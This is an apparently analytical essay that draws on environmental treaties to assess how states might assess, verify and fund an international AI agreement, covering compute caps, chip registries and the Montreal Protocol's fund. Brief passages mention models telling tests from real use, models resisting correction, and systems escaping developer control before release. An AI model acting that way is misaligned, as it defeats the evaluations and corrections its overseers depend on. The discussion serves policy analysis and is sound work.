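The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to give governments a common view of AI risk. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews the available research and does not recommend policies.

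Experts agree much more about some dangers than others. The 2026 edition notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Experts are much more divided about whether developers could lose control of a more capable system, which some find implausible and others think likely.

The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. The panel's mandate excludes military uses. The United States voted against the appointment of the members in February 2026, which is a serious weakness because the panel needs information from American companies.

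Neither body has an equivalent of EMEP's measuring stations. Both depend largely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish, and the companies know most about their own systems. Britain was in a similar position in the early 1980s, when the electricity company had the most to lose from regulation and paid for much of the research. Its joint study with the Scandinavians suggests that research funded by an interested party can still change that party's mind, provided the other side takes part.

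Evaluators can measure well how often a model succeeds at set tasks, such as finding security flaws or planning a laboratory procedure. They can also try to get around its safeguards. Success at a task shows that the model has that ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent test runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of runs like those. At a million runs a day, that rate would still allow up to about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models have become better at distinguishing between the two.

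Tests of today's models cannot directly measure the risk from systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can look for early signs, such as a model that resists correction, but they disagree about how these signs will change as models become more capable. Scientists studying acid rain, by contrast, could measure the damage in lakes that had already become acidic.

### Whether research could settle the disagreement in time

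Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish fairly soon. They can test whether a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon by comparing novices who use the model with novices who do not, although testing the most dangerous steps would be unsafe. They can also test whether particular safeguards withstand determined attacks. Each new model needs new tests, but governments would not have to wait decades for useful answers.

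Research is much less likely to show in advance at what level of capability developers would lose control. A limit on training compute would need an estimate of that level, and current estimates of the danger are far too imprecise. The experiments suggest that better estimates may do little to increase cooperation among governments until the remaining uncertainty is quite small. Barrett and Dannenberg add that warning signs of a climate tipping point may arrive too late to act on, or not at all. The same could be true of warning signs for AI.

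Other disagreements are about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe is worth taking for faster growth or a military lead. More research would not resolve them, and some research could make them worse. For example, a test of a model's usefulness in war also shows a government what it would give up by accepting a limit.

The German example suggests that the most helpful research would give governments evidence, from scientists they trust, that their own companies' systems endanger their own country. Joint testing by American and Chinese researchers might produce such evidence if both sides could examine the same models without revealing military secrets. This inference rests on one environmental case in which domestic politics also pushed towards action, so it is a reason to try joint testing, not a prediction that it will work.

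Time is the greater obstacle. The first binding sulphur cuts came 18 years after Odén's article, and the first ceilings based on critical loads came 27 years after it. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years. An agreement on safeguards against biological misuse could use tests that evaluators can already run, but governments that want a compute cap would probably have to agree on one before experts agree on how much compute is dangerous.

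## Verification: what monitoring achieved and what it would have to detect in AI

Governments that agree on a limit still need to know whether the others are keeping to it. In the assurance problem described earlier, reliable verification might be most of what an agreement needs. If a state would rather cheat whatever its rival does, verification helps only when getting caught has consequences.

### Reports, measurements and inspections

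Most environmental treaties rely on self-reporting, in which each government tells the others what it has done. *Literature on the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (1999), a review by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that these reports were often late, incomplete or hard to compare. In February 1996, nearly four years after states signed the climate convention, only 29 of 36 parties had any emissions data available for 1990, the base year. Developing countries reported more under the Montreal Protocol once its fund paid for the work, but experts still doubted the accuracy of national reports in general.

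Independent measurement is a check on such reports. The EMEP stations, for example, sampled Europe's air and rain regardless of what governments said about their power stations. Inspectors can also visit regulated sites, but few environmental treaties provide for this. In 1992, GAO examined eight major agreements and found that only one, on trade in endangered species, gave its secretariat specific authority to assess compliance. That secretariat had a staff of 18 for 112 member countries. The usual explanation is that governments did not want outsiders policing them.

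Weak monitoring did little visible harm as long as treaties required little. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, points out in *Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification* that governments with trivial obligations had few incentives to cheat, so they did not need close monitoring. The environmental record therefore contains few tests of whether monitoring works against states with strong reasons to cheat, as it would have to under a cap on training compute.

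Detecting a violation is also different from attributing it to whoever committed it. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks whether the victims can do each. An exporter shut out by an illegal tariff knows about the tariff and which government imposed it. Fishing crews can see that a shared stock is shrinking, but not who took too much. When a country secretly builds weapons or makes ozone-depleting gases, the victims may notice nothing.

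Dai argues that states will pay a treaty organisation to look for violations when they are the victims and cannot easily see the violations themselves, as under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In many environmental regimes, governments also want to protect their own industries from expensive rules, so they leave much of the monitoring to campaign groups. An AI cap would resemble the nuclear case, because the victim of a secret training run would be a rival state with no obvious way of noticing it. The United States and China would therefore have a stronger motive to pay for monitoring than most parties to environmental treaties, though they would not necessarily be more willing to admit inspectors.

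### Two rules for the same tankers

The oil tanker regime provides the best environmental evidence on verification, because MARPOL applied two kinds of rules to the same industry at the same time. About 0.4 per cent of a tanker's cargo clung to the tanks after delivery, which came to 400 tons on an average ship. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, reports that tankers once flushed a million tons or more of this oil into the sea each year, about twice as much as they spilled in accidents.

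One kind of rule limited how much oil captains could discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, a discharge could leave no visible trace on the water. Farther out, a ship could release at most 60 litres per mile. Over a whole voyage, it could release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. For the average tanker, that came to less than 7 tons, so the captain had to keep more than 98 per cent of the residue on board.

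These limits were hard to police. Aircraft and naval patrols could look for slicks, but a ship could discharge its oil at night or far from land, and a slick does not show which ship made it. Only a ship's country of registration could prosecute violations of the 60-litre limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports could check the limit for the whole voyage, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks must have emptied them somewhere. But the oil usually washed up on other countries' beaches, so the exporting countries had little reason to inspect tankers.

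MARPOL's other rules required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

On cost alone, one would have expected shipowners to prefer the discharge limits to the equipment rules. The segregated tanks required by the equipment rules added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, although much of that saving probably went to the oil company that owned the cargo. Oil companies and shipowners supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states opposed the equipment rules.

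Yet captains widely ignored the discharge limits, while almost all owners installed the equipment. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* describes compliance with the equipment rules as "dramatically higher". Both kinds of rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipowners strong economic reasons to cheat. Mitchell concludes that the difference must come from how the regime checked and enforced the rules.

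A captain who broke the discharge limits did so for a few hours at sea, but a tanker without the required tanks broke the equipment rules every day, and anyone who went aboard could see it. To evade the equipment rules, an owner needed a shipyard to build the ship, a surveyor to certify it, an insurer to cover it and ports to admit it. Surveyors, insurers and port officials already examined ships for other reasons, so governments needed few new inspectors. Port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the equipment, and the owner earned nothing from it while it was detained.

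The equipment rules also let the few governments that cared most about oil pollution inspect and detain ships in their own harbours, without waiting for a reluctant country of registration to prosecute. Mitchell argues in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (1994) that the successful rules exploited such differences between states, preventing most violations and deterring the rest. A tanker with segregated tanks had no oily ballast to pump out, so nobody had to monitor the ship at sea.

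The tanker case is good evidence that monitoring works better when a rule covers something inspectors can easily see. It comes from only one regime, and a tanker with the right equipment could still dump the residue from washing its cargo tanks. But comparing two rules within a regime avoids many of the differences between treaties that weaken Hoffman and colleagues' finding of no benefit from transparency or oversight.

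The system depends on shipowners needing genuine papers. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List describes "shadow fleet" tankers, which operate outside the ordinary shipping system. One had a forged insurance certificate from Comoros, a false Aruban flag and a digital identity from Palau. Surveyors and insurers have little influence over an owner who can trade without them.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

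The Montreal Protocol phased out CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. The worldwide ban on producing it for such uses took effect in 2010, and governments then reported production close to zero. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but then the decline slowed by about half.

Scientists can detect new emissions of a gas when the amount in the atmosphere falls more slowly than before, without visiting factories or trusting government reports. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the world emits 60,000 tonnes a year, the total falls by 40,000. If the total later falls by only 20,000 in a year, emissions must have risen to 80,000, unless the atmosphere has started destroying the gas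 more slowly.

Scientists reported in 2018 that CFC-11 emissions had begun to rise five years earlier. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so higher emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making more. But the increase was large enough to suggest unreported production, and later research supported that conclusion.

Global measurements could not show where the gas came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where readings jump when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used computer models of the weather to work out which emissions would have produced the readings.

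The extra gas came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, says that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which more than doubled its emissions. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. UNEP says that nobody could locate the rest because the stations did not cover enough of the world.

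The studies and other investigations then prompted the Chinese government to crack down on illegal production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that the region emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than the 7,200 tonnes it emitted each year before the rise. Rigby reports in *Rapid reduction in CFC-11 emissions globally and from China* that global emissions also fell rapidly that year. It took scientists five years to detect the violation, six to attribute a large part of it, and nearly eight to publish evidence that it had stopped.

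The case shows the value of measurements that governments do not control, since governments had reported production near zero. But CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect because it stays in the atmosphere for decades and spreads around the world, so stations far from any factory can eventually measure it. A short-lived gas released where there are no stations could escape notice, and researchers can only study violations that somebody has discovered.

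The long delay also did less harm than it would with many other violations, because damage to the ozone layer, like damage from acid rain, builds up gradually.

### What monitors could detect in AI

Two reports examine in detail how states could verify an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that well-resourced governments would try to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also looks for methods that would work against a determined state, but covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

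Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared activity. For a declared training run, monitors must check that it took place as described and that the resulting model has the required properties, such as safe results on particular tests. To rule out undeclared activity, they must check that known data centres do no undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large number of chips scattered over many sites.

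Scher and Thiergart would begin by locating advanced chips. Inspectors would count them in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none left. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make these chips and a developer might divide one training run among many buildings. The weak point is that inspectors could miss chips smuggled or stockpiled before the count began.

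The next step is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The operator lists what its chips did, the auditors check the list, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Auditors could check an entry by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both governments trust.

Auditors could check an operator's records by repeating a random sample of the listed work. Suppose the operator lists 1,000 equal blocks of work and has disguised a secret training run as 10 of them. Auditors who repeat 50 random blocks have about a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one false block. If the secret run fills 100 blocks, the chance is over 99 per cent, so a large violation is much harder to hide than a small one. Detection also depends on the repeated block revealing that it is false, and Baker and colleagues list data and code designed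 to fool such checks among the unsolved problems.

The table summarises the main methods, drawing on both reports.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The stated size and purpose of each training run | Leave a run out | Ready |
| Chip counts and cameras | Chips missing from a declared data centre | Use chips that were never registered | Ready if governments admit inspectors |
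| Compute accounting | Training disguised as permitted work | Falsify data and code to pass a partial check | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Power sensors and network taps | Activity that does not match the declaration | Tamper with the devices or imitate permitted work | Needs research and new devices |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location or a record of its work | Extract the chip's secret key or tamper with its design | Needs more secure chips |
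| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | Employ few people and choose loyal ones | Ready, but reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and stolen or smuggled chips | Keep the project off networks and away from informants | Ready, but reliability unknown |

On-chip mechanisms could locate a chip without an inspector. The chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, using a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers would narrow the location. But a government that extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

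They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but very slow links to the outside. The outside links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. This would probably need only small changes to existing technology, along with inspectors to check that nobody had added faster cables.

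In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the verification methods they examined needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor that could monitor existing chips. They expected that engineers could design and test this processor in less than two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

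Baker and colleagues hope that six largely independent layers of verification would eventually support one another. Six fully independent layers, each with a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, would together have an 88 per cent chance. The true figure would be lower because whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a government that staffed a secret project with loyal people would weaken both.

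Scher and Thiergart nonetheless think that states could verify many agreements fairly soon if they gave inspectors enough access. An inspector who can enter a building, count the chips and examine the code relies less on tamper-proof hardware. But the same access would expose military and commercial secrets, and most of the methods that would best protect those secrets are not ready.

### Data centres as tankers

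AI chips share some of the features that made tanker equipment easy to check. Few companies make them, and using them in large numbers requires buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A registry like the one Belfield proposes could track each chip from the factory to the data centre, much as surveyors track a ship from its construction. If chipmakers refused to supply or repair unregistered chips, a developer would need their cooperation to cheat, just as a shipowner needed the cooperation of a shipyard and an insurer.

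The closest equivalent to segregated ballast tanks is a chip or network that cannot take part in a forbidden training run. A registry alone does less, because it shows where a chip is but not whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. Existing chips would remain a problem until owners modified or replaced them. MARPOL dealt with the same problem in older ships by giving their owners a choice of equipment.

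A tanker's residue did not become easier to hide each year, but dangerous AI clusters may, because algorithms are improving. A registry that covers every dangerous cluster today may miss some in two years, even if it never loses track of a chip. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are getting better at dividing training among distant sites. Inspectors may have to watch data centres they could once have ignored.

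Foreign scientists also cannot detect AI training by sampling the atmosphere, because it leaves no trace that spreads around the world. Training a model releases heat and uses electricity, but so does any other work in a data centre. Satellite images may reveal a large new building without showing what its computers do. A developer can also keep a finished model to itself and use it for research or military planning, so outsiders may learn of it only when it affects them, or never.

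An undeclared cluster may be easier to attribute than CFC-11 emissions were. Scientists knew that somebody was making the gas a year before they could say where much of it came from. An inspector who finds an undeclared cluster already knows which country it is in, though a foreign company may be renting it. But if a dangerous model causes damage over the internet, the victims might not know who trained it or who was using it.

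### How much cheating an agreement could survive

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible, but that compliance makes sense if cheating is detectable and the consequences for the violator are serious enough. How quickly monitors must detect cheating depends on what a violator could achieve before being caught.

This can be roughly calculated for a cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading chip from 2023 achieves in training. Reaching the cap then takes about 69 million chip-hours. The right-hand column shows how long it would take to train a model of the same capability after better algorithms had cut the compute needed to a quarter, which would happen in two years if the requirement halved annually.

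| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time with algorithms four times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2 years |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 20,000 | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 100,000 | 4 weeks | 1 week |

Newer chips would shorten all these times, and slow connections between scattered sites would lengthen them. A violator would have to exceed the cap to gain anything, but not necessarily by much.

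If monitors took five years to notice, as they did with CFC-11, about 1,600 hidden chips could reach the cap. If inspectors visited every six months and found the chips, they would stop a cluster of 5,000 long before it reached the cap, but they might be too late to stop one of 20,000. A cluster of 100,000 would reach the cap between visits, but it would be hard to conceal because it would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity. The most dangerous violations may therefore involve mid-sized clusters, small enough to hide and large enough to reach the cap within months. Better algorithms would shift that range towards smaller clusters, eventually below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

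International chip controls could tolerate small losses. A few hundred smuggled chips would take decades to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the speeds in the table, but losses add up, so the registry would have to track the total number missing. An annual count might be enough for small sites, but large ones would need cameras or other continuous monitoring because their chips could do so much computation in a few weeks.

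Under shared safety standards, a developer that ran a test a few weeks late might do little harm if the model stayed switched off until then. The delay would matter much more if employees were already using the model, since a system can escape its developer's control before release. Inspectors would therefore need access to unreleased models and some assurance that the model they tested was the one the company used. Scher and Thiergart suggest secure chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. They caution that tests for many important properties are still poor, so even an authentic test may not be informative.

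Safeguards against misuse are easier to check in models that the public can use, because foreign experts can try to get around those safeguards. This is the nearest thing AI has to sampling the atmosphere. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can fix a weakness or withdraw the model, so the agreement may survive a violation lasting days or even weeks. If users can download the model, nobody can recall the copies, so testing has to come before release.

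How quickly a government needs to report an AI incident depends on the incident. A government could report a minor failure months late without much harm. If an AI system were spreading through computer networks, or appeared to be launching an attack on behalf of a foreign state, other governments might need to know within hours. It is also hard to verify that a government has reported every incident, because silence could mean that nothing had happened or that the government was hiding something. Only a whistleblower, an intelligence agency or the damage itself would be likely to reveal an unreported incident.

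A compute cap leaves the least room for late detection. A factory that stops making CFC-11 stops adding to the damage, but a developer that finishes a forbidden model can copy it and keep using it after inspectors arrive. Monitors would ideally find the training run before it ended. The parties could also set the cap well below the level they considered dangerous, so that a run at twice the limit would still be relatively safe, but they do not know where that level is. A safety margin also would not reassure a government that mainly feared its rival would use the months before detection to take the lead.

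## Side payments: paying states to join and comply

Monitoring can show a government that others are keeping the rules, but it does not help a government that would lose by keeping them. In the earlier power station example, the country that installs the filter loses 4 and the other countries gain 24. If they pay it anything between 4 and 24, every country gains. A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that makes joining or complying with a treaty worthwhile for a state.

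Side payments have three main uses. They can cover compliance costs for a country that accepts a rule but can't easily afford to follow it, persuade a country to join when it would otherwise stay out, and build administrative ability, for example by training customs officers to recognise a banned gas. The ozone regime's Multilateral Fund does all three.

### How the Multilateral Fund works

The Montreal Protocol originally gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to make their cuts, but no dedicated money. Kelly's 2004 evaluation for the World Bank, *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, reports that this did not satisfy them. Led by China and India, both large producers of ozone-depleting substances, they insisted that industrialised countries pay all the extra costs of the transition. The parties agreed in June 1990 and created the Multilateral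 Fund. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need, and the conference of the parties sets a budget. Industrialised countries fund it, roughly in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations budget. Each can spend up to 20 per cent of its contribution on projects it runs directly with a developing country, according to the Multilateral Fund.

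A developing country applies through one of four agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization or UNEP. The country and the agency draw up a national programme, including the laws the country will need. The fund's secretariat in Montreal examines the proposed projects, and an Executive Committee of seven donor and seven recipient countries decides on them. A decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group (Ozone Secretariat, *Executive Committee*). A proposal supported by all seven donors but only three recipients would therefore fail, even with ten of the 14 votes.

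The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of giving up a controlled substance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents, retraining, the early closure of factories and, for a limited period, higher running costs. The committee takes savings into account. Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on new machines and $300,000 on patents and training. The new coolant costs $200,000 a year more, but the machines save $50,000 a year in electricity. Over a two-year transition, the incremental cost is $2.6 million.

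Under this formula, a country can ask for the cost of converting its factories, but not for a share of what the ozone layer is worth to everyone else. The committee has to judge what a factory's owner would have done without a grant. If the owner was about to replace the old machines anyway, much of the $2 million is not an extra cost. Measuring a treaty's effect raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the treaty.

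By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, the committee had approved $4.49 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026, the committee had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The fund counts 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting production and consumption ended since 1991, with each substance weighted by how much it depletes ozone relative to CFC-11. That comes to about $8,800 of approved funding per weighted tonne, although some of the money went to projects on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not deplete ozone.

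### What the evaluations credit it with

The best evidence that the fund bought participation comes from China. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao, 2002) found that access to the fund was a major impetus for China's ratification. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits both the money and the trade restrictions. It is hard to say how much each contributed. But China and India had demanded the money and joined soon after they got it, so the money probably made a real difference, at least to when they joined.

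Zhao also compared funding individual projects with funding a whole sector. Under project funding, one factory could take a grant to convert while a competitor expanded its CFC production. Sector funding closed major loopholes of this kind, and Zhao judges it far more effective. China met its targets to freeze CFCs by 1999 and halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, by 2002. This comparison holds the country and the treaty constant, much as Mitchell's tanker study did. However, sector funding came later, when China's first binding limits were close or already in force, so the deadlines may explain part of its success.

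Kelly reports that in its first decade the fund concentrated on large users of the chemicals, where a grant could achieve a lot at low cost. Many small firms remained, and Kelly regrets that the fund did not have a strategy for them from the start. By the end of that decade, World Bank projects had phased out about 122,100 weighted tonnes, at roughly $4,900 per weighted tonne.

MOPAN, a network of donor countries that assesses international organisations, also credits the fund with contributing significantly to the phase-out. Its *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) finds that the fund had met, or was on track to meet, most of the protocol's targets for developing countries. But MOPAN criticised the fund's own evaluations for presenting results without explaining them, and its project proposals for giving too little attention to whether results would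 last. The CFC-11 case shows that they may not: illegal producers still supplied the foam industry years after China had accepted money to close its CFC plants.

These evaluations mostly measure whether funded projects and countries met their targets, without estimating what would have happened without the fund. Some factories would have switched anyway, because their export customers no longer wanted products containing CFCs or because the substitutes became cheaper. The fund's total therefore probably overstates the effect of the grants. But it may understate the fund's wider effect if the prospect of money persuaded a government to regulate firms that never received any.

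### Aid to the former Soviet states

Russia and several of its neighbours counted as industrialised countries under the protocol, so they had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1995, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus were among the states that told the other parties they would miss the deadline. The parties asked them for detailed plans and supported their requests for aid from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in poorer countries.

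The Global Environment Facility's evaluation office (GEF IEO) counts 25 projects in 18 countries between 1993 and 2007, worth more than $183 million. According to its review, the Russian project was meant to let Russia make a credible start on its obligations with as little economic disruption as possible. A separate World Bank programme paid Russian producers to close their plants, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

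The Ecologic Institute's *Study of Impacts of GEF Activities on Phase-Out of Ozone Depleting Substances* concludes that the aid was crucial. By 1997, the countries it reviewed had cut their consumption of these substances by about 90 per cent from the level of the 1980s. But industrial output had collapsed across much of the region during the same years, so some of that cut was due to the recession rather than the aid. The closure of the Russian plants is better evidence that the aid worked. Those plants had survived the collapse, so they were presumably still worth something to their owners, who shut them after being paid to do so.

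The aid to the former Soviet states is a good example of money covering the cost of compliance. Those states had already accepted the rule, and the aid came with plans and deadlines. The case is weaker evidence about how to win over a government that rejects the rule itself.

### Salt in the Rhine

State-owned potash mines in Alsace, eastern France, discharged large amounts of waste salt into the Rhine, which damaged crops and drinking water downstream in the Netherlands. In 1976, the Rhine states signed a convention under which France would cut the discharge in stages by 60 kilograms of chloride a second. The Netherlands, the main victim, agreed to pay the largest share of the cost, 34 per cent. France and Germany would pay 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent.

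The payments did not end the dispute. France planned to inject the first 20 kilograms a second into the ground, and people in Alsace feared this would pollute their own drinking water. In 1979 the French government withdrew the convention from parliament, and the Netherlands recalled its ambassador in protest. The convention came into force only in 1985, and France began storing salt on land in 1987, eleven years after signing.

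In 1991, the governments settled for a less demanding plan, under which France would hold back salt only when the river became too salty at the Dutch border. The mines closed in 2002 as the potash ran out. In 2004, an arbitral tribunal was still working out how much unspent Dutch money France had to return.

The main obstacle in France was the risk to Alsace's water, not the price. The payments went towards the cost of disposal but did not compensate the people of Alsace for that risk. The arrangement was also hard to defend in the Netherlands, because many people thought a polluter should pay for its own clean-up. Donors to the Multilateral Fund faced less of this objection because rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. The Rhine bargain was slow even though it involved very few parties, so a small group does not guarantee a quick agreement.

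### Extortion, wasted money and shortfalls

A country that needs 4 to install a filter may hold out for much more if it knows that its neighbours would gain 24. It may even pollute more so that others will pay it to stop. The climate regime created a similar incentive by letting factories in developing countries that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 earn carbon credits for destroying a waste gas, HFC-23. In 2007, Michael Wara estimated that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while the equipment to destroy the gas would have cost less than €100 million. A later study by Lambert Schneider found that some plants generated more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

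Paying only incremental costs removes most of the profit from such behaviour, but it does not guarantee that a problem stays solved. In November 2026, the parties to the Montreal Protocol were still discussing why atmospheric measurements imply more HFC-23 emissions than countries report, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Donors can also waste money on changes that would have happened anyway. Zhao recommends funding sectors where manufacturers have little reason of their own to comply, and making further grants depend on evidence of compliance. Recent results on HFCs show how hard it is to tell whether money was needed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), named after the 2016 agreement to reduce these gases, reports that almost all parties have met their first targets. The fund had approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries. But for most developing countries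 the first target was only a freeze at a baseline that left room for growth, so many might have met it without help.

A fund may also receive less than its recipients need. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) puts the expert panel's estimate of need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. The parties agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the rest is left over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) ("The parties approved a replenishment of 695 million dollars") reports that many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs.

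The Multilateral Fund reports a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, but its Executive Committee approved projects worth only $138.2 million in 2025. Three years at that rate would use about $415 million. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) called the underspending a missed opportunity. A bigger budget would not help much unless countries prepared projects faster and the committee approved them faster.

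### Why the statistics look worse than the case studies

The Oslo-Seattle project recorded whether regimes used "selective incentives", meaning rewards and penalties that depend on what each member does. Breitmeier and colleagues found an average partial correlation of 0.13 between these incentives and behaviour change, and 0.02 between the incentives and how far a regime solved its problem. The incentives were therefore associated with less than 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour change and almost none of the variation in problem-solving.

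The regressions are less discouraging but very imprecise. For behaviour change, the coefficient is 1.427 (standard error 0.900), so a one-step increase in incentives multiplied the odds of substantial change by about four, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 24. For problem-solving, the coefficient is 0.014, which leaves the odds almost unchanged, but the interval includes large effects in either direction.

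Neither result shows that side payments fail. The correlations use only 24 to 34 cases, and a correlation of 0.13 from 29 independent cases would have a 95 per cent interval of about −0.25 to 0.48. The term "selective incentives" also usually includes penalties, so these results may not be about money. As with enforcement, governments may use payments mainly for the most difficult problems, which would hide some of the payments' benefit.

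The case studies probably have the opposite bias and make side payments look more effective than they are. Researchers have written a great deal about the Multilateral Fund partly because the ozone regime succeeded, and substitutes for CFCs turned out to be affordable. The Rhine convention is not in the Oslo-Seattle sample, and a reader who knew only the Rhine case would think much less of side payments. Overall, the evidence supports paying states that face a known and limited cost, if somebody checks that they meet the conditions of payment, but it does not support the general claim that treaties with payments work better.

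### Sharing the benefits of AI

Most countries have no company that can train a frontier model. An AI agreement would still need many of them to join, because a developer might move to a country outside it. They would lose fairly little at first, since they have no frontier AI industry to restrict. But they might refuse if the agreement seemed designed to keep them dependent on American or Chinese companies.

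Several proposals would offer such countries a share of the benefits. In 2024, an advisory body to the United Nations recommended a global fund for countries that lack computing power, data and skilled people. The same year, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", whose member countries would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems with other countries. In 2025, Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, distinguished three ways of sharing: providing resources such as computing power, providing access to AI systems, and distributing some of the profits. Belfield's plan to reserve the most advanced chips for countries in good standing with an international agency is also partly a side payment.

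A fund like the Multilateral Fund could pay to train inspectors, register chips and test models. These costs are modest and easy to define, and the work would build administrative ability that many governments lack. The ozone and former Soviet cases support this use of money more strongly than any other use.

Benefits other than money are riskier because some give states the capability the agreement is supposed to control. The table compares the main options.

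| What states share | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How it could spread dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Future instalments only | The recipient could buy chips with it |
| Use of models on the supplier's computers | Yes | Users could misuse them, though the supplier can monitor and block users |
| Rented computing power | Yes | Customers could train their own models, though the supplier can see how much they use |
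| Chips | Only by refusing repairs and new deliveries | Owners could train their own models |
| Downloadable models | No | Users could copy them and remove the safeguards |
| Testing methods and training for regulators | No | Some tests reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities |

Technology supplied for a good purpose can also cause harm. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Even the ozone regime had a milder version of this problem. Many factories replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also deplete ozone, or with HFCs, which warm the climate. In 2025, the fund approved $57.8 million for projects on HCFCs and $52.6 million for projects on HFCs.

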